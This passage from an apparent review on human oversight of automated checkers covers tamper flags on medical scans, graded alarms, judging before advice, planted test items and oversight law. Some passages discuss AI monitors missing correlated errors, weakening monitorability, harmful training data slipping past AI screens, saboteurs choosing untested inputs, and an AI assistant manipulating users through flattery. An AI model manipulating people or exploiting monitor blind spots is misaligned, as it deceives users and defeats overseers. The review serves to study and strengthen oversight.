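Checkers can also miss the same error because they all lack the same information. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code caught all five ordinary bugs in every run. When a bug broke a business rule that the code did not mention, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the rule was. Adding models from other families did not make detection of these bugs reliable.

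The human reviewer sees only flagged items, so even a perfect reviewer cannot catch an altered item that both checkers pass. Of 100 altered images, one would escape two independent checkers, and about five would escape two checkers whose misses have a correlation of 0.4.

### From medicine and security to AI oversight

The studies of doctors and security analysts suggest an argument against relying on people to oversee AI in this way:

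1. The reviewer has no evidence about the output apart from the checker's verdict.
2. The flags are either mostly false, so that the reviewer learns to dismiss them, or mostly trusted, so that the reviewer accepts them without checking.
3. The reviewer has little time for each one.
4. Therefore, the reviewer's decision adds little to the checker's.

People who review an AI's work can often check a flag themselves. A programmer who doubts a flag can run the code, test it on difficult inputs, or trace a result back to the data it came from. A radiologist cannot test a nodule in these ways. Users of an agent also know what they asked for, which the checker has to infer. For much AI-written code, the reviewer is therefore closer to the prescriber with a drug reference than to an expert who cannot check.

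Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, and a saboteur can choose others. They also cannot settle whether a piece of work should exist. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three AI reviewers with people who had reviewed instruction files for coding agents. The AI reviewers raised 5% to 7% of the verifiable concerns that people had raised, such as outdated facts, and at most 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction was justified.

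That result is evidence against the argument's conclusion. The files' authors acted on 71% of the concerns that people raised, all three AI reviewers missed, and whose outcome is known. The people clearly had something to add, but only because they read the whole file. A pipeline that showed them only the AI's flags would have hidden most of the problems they were good at finding.

The two halves of the second premise describe different workplaces. Where real problems are rare, most flags will be false, as the forensic pipeline shows. Whether reviewers then learn to dismiss flags depends on feedback, which is better in AI oversight than in tamper detection. A programmer who ignores a correct flag about a bug often discovers the mistake when the program fails, and can gradually learn how far to trust the checker. Someone who ignores a flag on a subtly altered scan may never find out that the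 scan was altered.

People can also rely too much on a checker that is often wrong. On the difficult sentences in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the checker was right only about 60% of the time, and raters still followed it too often when it gave its reasons. Showing the checker's evidence without its conclusion worked for the less practised raters, but that evidence consisted of quotations that anyone could read. A tamper detector might instead show a map of odd noise in an image, and few people could tell from the map whether the detector was right.

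The third premise, a shortage of time, holds for permission prompts, which arrive by the dozen while the user is doing something else. The engineer who checks the AI's reviews of his colleagues' work also runs three or four agents at once. But the shortage is partly a choice, because auto mode prompts the user far less often, and a company could use the time saved to have someone examine the few commands that could do lasting damage. Unlike a patient on the way to surgery, an agent can usually wait for an answer.

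In other respects, AI oversight may be harder than the medical comparison suggests. A scanner does not change in ways that make its images harder to check, but many of the properties that let monitors catch AI models are weakening, some faster than expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training data can pass an AI screen. If the producer and checker are similar models, the checker is most likely to fail where the producer does.

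In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts did little rubber-stamping of the AI's "malicious" verdicts, which counts against the claim that people approve whatever a checker flags. But the same analysts accepted many of its wrong "not malicious" verdicts, even though they had those emails in front of them. In a pipeline that shows people only the flagged items, nobody can question a wrong "safe" verdict.

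## Ways to make the human check useful, and how well they are tested

An expert who has only the flag can pass it on or discard it, but this adds nothing to the detector's verdict. An organisation can give the expert something to check, present the verdict differently, test the expert with planted items, or stop asking for their judgement. Most experiments test ways of presenting the verdict, although in theory better evidence should help more.

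### Giving the expert something to check

Manzey and colleagues measured how much an independent check helps. In their first chemical-plant experiment, described in the theory section, students could not check the alarms, and many ignored unreliable ones. In the second, students could look at a container's data before deciding, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This held even when checking took more effort, but the effect depended on how much other work the students had.

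In a later experiment with 60 participants in the same simulated plant, those who had an ordinary alarm and a way to check it checked 92% of the alarms. They made far fewer mistakes than people who could not check, but got less of their other work done. The check was unusually good, because a faulty container showed 16 marks instead of 15 and a quick count always gave the right answer.

For tampering, a digital signature comes closest to such a check. When a scanner saves an image, it computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The scanner uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which it attaches to the file. The radiologist's software computes the hash again and uses the scanner's public key to check that the signature matches. An attacker can alter the scan and compute a new hash, but cannot sign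 that hash without the secret key.

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the file was authentic when it was signed. Mirsky and colleagues showed that scans can be altered on a hospital's network. Checking signatures will expose this tampering if the scanner signs each scan, but if the hospital's archive signs scans as they arrive, a scan altered on the way will get a valid signature. Malicious software inside the scanner could also alter a scan before it is signed. Cameras have the same weakness. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a user got a Z6III camera to sign a picture that came from elsewhere.

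A check can also fail for a harmless reason, such as hospital software removing the patient's name from a scan. C2PA, an open standard backed by companies including Adobe and Microsoft, deals with this by recording edits. A camera or program attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and each later program that supports the standard adds a signed record of its changes. An editor can then see, for example, that someone cropped and brightened a photograph.

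Many websites strip these records from uploaded pictures, and forgers can remove them too. People can therefore learn little from a missing record on a stranger's photograph. A hospital, however, controls its own scanners and archive, so it could require a signature on every new scan and treat a missing one as a warning. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has supported signatures since the early 2000s, but hospitals seldom use them.

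The RSNA press release recommends invisible watermarks and signatures that identify the technologist who took the image. Hartung and colleagues recommend C2PA for scientific images and add that journals can enforce it only if authors submit their original files. Neither source tests its proposal. The mathematics of signatures is well established, but a hospital would also need to know how often its software breaks them and what staff do when a check fails. If most failures are harmless, staff may start ignoring them.

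A stored original is more informative than a signature because it shows what changed. If the scanner still has its own copy, a technician can compare it with the scan in the archive and see whether someone added or removed a nodule. The comparison fails if the attacker altered the scan before the scanner stored it, or altered both copies.

A repeat scan works even when nobody kept an original. Suppose that attackers only add nodules, and that a real nodule has a 1 in 20 chance of not appearing on the repeat, because it has cleared up or the radiologist misses it. If a flagged nodule does not appear on the repeat, the odds of tampering rise from 1 to 55 to about 1 to 3. The flag is still more likely to be wrong than right, but the radiologist no longer has to decide whether the first scan was altered, because the new scan shows the patient's condition now. A repeat scan does mean another dose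 of X-rays and a delay, and an attacker still on the network can alter the second scan too.

### Graded flags and stated error rates

A yes-or-no flag hides how suspicious the detector was. A likelihood alarm has at least two levels, such as "warning" for weaker evidence and "alarm" for stronger. The detector in the theory section can illustrate this. A graded display could use its original threshold for warnings and the stricter one from the same section for alarms:

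| Display | Scans | Altered | Acting is cheaper when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alarm" | About 570 | 70 (12%) | More than 7 false alarms |
| "Warning" | About 4,515 | 20 (0.4%) | More than 225 false alarms |
| Nothing | About 94,915 | 10 (0.01%) | More than 9,500 false alarms |

Grading flags as alarms or warnings gives an expert who cannot check them a reason to treat them differently. A radiologist who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless repeat scan should act on the alarms and ignore the warnings. If the flags were not graded, the same radiologist should ignore all 5,085, including the 70 on altered scans that grading would have marked as alarms.

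People do use the grades. In the 60-person experiment, participants had either an ordinary alarm or a graded one, with or without a way to check it. Among those who couldn't check, people with ordinary alarms responded to roughly two thirds of them, while those with grades responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer mistakes. When people could check, both groups made equally few mistakes, but those with grades saved time by checking only 37% of the alarms.

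Further experiments found smaller benefits or none. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* found that graded alarms had no advantage over ordinary ones once checking became more costly. Another experiment compared four alarms that nobody could check: one with three grades of alert, one with two grades, a lenient yes-or-no alarm, and a strict yes-or-no alarm. The lenient alarm was right 43% of the time and the strict one 69%.

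The strict yes-or-no alarm worked best. Everyone who had it responded to every alarm and to nothing else, while people with the other alarms ignored many alerts. As a result, people with the strict alarm let the fewest faults through, even though the alarm itself missed more faults than the others did. Most people with the three-grade alarm ignored the lowest grade, so they treated it much like a strict yes-or-no alarm.

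This supports Sorkin and Woods's point that designers should consider how people will respond to the flags when setting the threshold. But nearly a third of the containers in that experiment were faulty. Where 1 scan in 1,000 is altered, only 12% of flags are right even at the strict threshold in the table, and people might ignore those too.

Another option is to tell people how often the detector is wrong, both when it raises a flag and when it doesn't. Manzey and colleagues gave students both error rates. Students mostly trusted a green light (no flag) when it was usually right. In one group, 59% of the green lights were wrong, so overriding every one would have earned the most points. Those students became more suspicious, but only two of them overrode nearly all the green lights.

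The wording also matters. In one of three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, described the same error rate to some people as the AI's accuracy and to others as its risk of error. The risk wording did more to protect people from the AI's biases, but a label that emphasises error might also make people doubt correct verdicts.

A hospital that wants to print error rates next to a flag needs to know how common tampering is at that hospital, and no seller can supply that figure. A radiologist can't work out from a label such as "95% accurate" how many flagged or unflagged scans have been altered. For the detector in the theory section, an accurate label would give those rates as about 1 in 56 flagged scans and about 1 in 9,500 unflagged scans, if the estimated base rate is right.

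Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose software that does this calculation for security analysts. It adjusts a detector's scores to match how often attacks occur in the data, then recommends escalating an alert whenever the probability of an attack exceeds the threshold explained in the theory section. They treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

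The proposal greatly reduced the total cost of mistakes in a simulation, but the simulation used fixed rules in place of analysts. The rule representing analysts with a badly designed display escalated only alerts that scored 70% or more, while the rule for the proposed design had a 9% threshold, so it was bound to miss fewer attacks. One of the safeguards also has no effect, because it escalates alerts with probabilities between 45% and 55%, which the 9% threshold has already caught. The proposal is sensible, but the simulation provides no evidence about how people would respond to it.

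### Recording a judgement before the verdict appears

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 members of the public looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested substitutes and was wrong a quarter of the time.

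Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs: answering before seeing the suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to request it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Help from the AI | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation | 8% | 56% |
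| Forcing design | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall, forcing made almost no difference. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so forcing made people resist good advice as well as bad. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a 30-second delay.

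Yan (2026) tested the order of judgement and advice more directly in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. One group judged each classroom scenario before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. The trainees chose both a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half of the recommendations contained a plausible mistake.

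When the recommendation was misleading, judging first multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.9, which would raise accuracy from, for example, 40% to about 56%. When the recommendation was good, judging first multiplied the odds by 0.82, a difference that chance could explain. If the true effect is that large, it would lower accuracy from, for example, 70% to about 66%.

With these illustrative figures, judging first helps overall only if the advice is wrong more than about one time in five. In Yan's experiment, the advice was wrong half the time. Many real systems are wrong much less often, so judging first could do more harm than good, even though it protects people from rare mistakes. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad those mistakes are.

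Other evidence also suggests that judging first helps protect people from wrong advice. In two experiments, people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and wrong advice did more harm when they saw it before making their own judgement. In Rainey and colleagues' X-ray experiment, everyone answered first and wrong advice did little harm, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

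Requiring more effort from people does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people talked to an AI assistant that used manipulative techniques, such as flattery, to steer their choices. A second AI watched the conversation and, for some participants, displayed a warning. The warning alone cut the share of choices that followed the assistant's steering from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. Each group had only about 30 people, so it is unclear whether writing a reply made the warning less effective.

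This experiment resembles a pipeline in which one AI checks another. Its most relevant finding is that the warning worked without making people better at noticing manipulation. Participants could mark messages as manipulative, but 80% never did. A flag shown to an expert who cannot see the tampering would also have to work without helping them notice it, so a wrong flag would influence them as much as a correct one.

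Judging first also assumes that the expert's own judgement is informative. A radiologist who sees nothing unusual in a good forgery will write "authentic" and may then defend that answer against a correct flag. For tamper flags, the better reason to record a first answer is to measure the flag's influence. The measure of compliance in the first section requires the person's threshold without the detector, which first answers provide. The record would also show when a radiologist had changed their answer only to match the software.

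### Planted test items

Airports test their screeners during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was inserted by the software. If it was, the screener inspects the image of the bag again without it. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who miss too many of these images.

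Planting targets measures how well screeners detect them. It may also keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear.

There is good evidence that planted items measure how well screeners detect real threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted items had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners passed 79% of covert tests on average, so a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted items would be expected to pass roughly 85%.

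A few planted items are not enough to judge one person. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. Buser and colleagues found that it grew with the number of items as a standard formula predicts:

r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. About 100 planted items gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, and reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 items in half a year. At the airport's planting rate of 2.9%, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would need about four months to see 100 planted items.

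There is much less evidence that planting improves the detection of real threats. Screeners at this airport found more of the planted items over the four years, but they may have learned to recognise the images, since each machine's library held about 1,000 and the airport replaced as few as 10% a year. Screeners also scored higher on planted items than in covert tests, so finding 90% of planted items does not mean that they would find 90% of real threats.

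Some planted images are also easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible faults, such as a knife passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of for weapons. Likewise, a radiologist tested with clumsy forgeries could learn to spot only those.

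To test how people handle tamper flags, a hospital would have to plant flags as well as altered scans. Suppose one radiologist confirms 41% of flags at random, and another confirms 90% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones. If 1.8% of flags are true, both confirm about 41% overall, and the hospital cannot tell them apart from its records. If the hospital then plants 50 flags on altered scans and 50 on authentic ones, the first radiologist would confirm about 20 of each, while the second would confirm 45 on altered scans and 20 on authentic ones. Someone who follows the detector would confirm nearly all 100.

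The hospital should also plant altered scans that carry no flag, because people in many of the experiments accepted a detector's reassurance too readily. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested unaided review in much the same way.

Planted items cause more problems in a hospital than at a checkpoint. If 2.9% of scans were planted forgeries and attackers altered 1 scan in 1,000, a radiologist would see 29 planted forgeries for every real one. This could make radiologists more suspicious of authentic scans. It could also teach them to trust real flags too much, if planted flags are right half the time and real ones hardly ever are. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing was planted. They recommend adding frequent covert tests.

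Above all, the planting software must restore the original scan before anyone acts on the report, because a planted tumour left in the patient's record does the same damage as an attacker's. An intruder who took over the software could also use it to alter scans inside the hospital, without needing CT-GAN.

### Taking the decision away from the expert

If planted items show that a radiologist cannot tell true flags from false ones, asking for their opinion on each flag wastes time and may let real forgeries through. The hospital can instead decide in advance what happens to flagged scans. The system could hold each one until a technician has compared it with the scanner's copy, or send it to a specialist, whose advantage would be access to the network logs.

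Like the rules for airport screeners, this suits flags that someone can resolve quickly. If each comparison takes half an hour, the detector in the theory section would create about 2,540 hours of work per 100,000 scans, or 28 hours for each altered scan it found. The stricter threshold would reduce the work to about 285 hours, or four hours per altered scan found, but the detector would miss 20 more altered scans.

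Putting a scan on hold can also harm the patient, who may wait longer for surgery, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies. An attacker might also exploit the rule to stop the hospital's work, by making harmless changes to hundreds of scans so that the hospital's own system puts them on hold.

People affected by a false flag need a way to appeal to someone who can look at other evidence and did not make the original decision, as the officer in Orion Newby's case did. Appeals will not correct missed forgeries, because without a flag patients have nothing to contest. Nobody appears to have tested automatic holds with appeal for tamper flags, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic and on the weakness of the human check they would replace.

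### When the law requires a human

Many laws instead require a person to review automated decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. He argues that they depend on oversight that people mostly cannot provide, because experiments show that reviewers follow bad advice, override good advice, and cannot reliably tell the two apart.

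Green argues that the policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help. A government agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person, not on the agency that bought the tool or the company that built it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review that case before the agency adopts the tool.

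One reply is that a human check can serve purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the examples of treating someone with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A doctor who explains to a patient why a scan needs repeating does something useful even if they cannot judge the flag. But these other purposes do not justify a policy whose stated aim is to catch the detector's mistakes.

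Another reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. Some human checks on AI meet these conditions, such as a programmer running code that a checker has flagged. An expert who has only a tamper flag lacks the knowledge, so Green's objection is strongest in this case. A hospital or agency could use planted items to test whether its reviewers add anything before relying on them, which could supply the evidence Green asks for.

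Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The listed uses include police software that assesses the reliability of evidence, a category that would cover many tamper detectors. A detector in a hospital or newsroom may not count as high-risk.

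Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, a video about AI's weaknesses did not significantly reduce radiologists' errors. The power to override may not help much either. A police examiner with one image file and no original could be aware of automation bias and free to reject the flag, yet have no basis for doing so. The requirement to understand a system's limits is more promising, if providers meet it by stating how often the system is wrong when it flags a file and when it does not, in conditions like the examiner's.

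Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They can at least compare two faces. A similar rule for tamper flags would help only if the reviewers had an original or a provenance record to consult, because they cannot see the tampering themselves.
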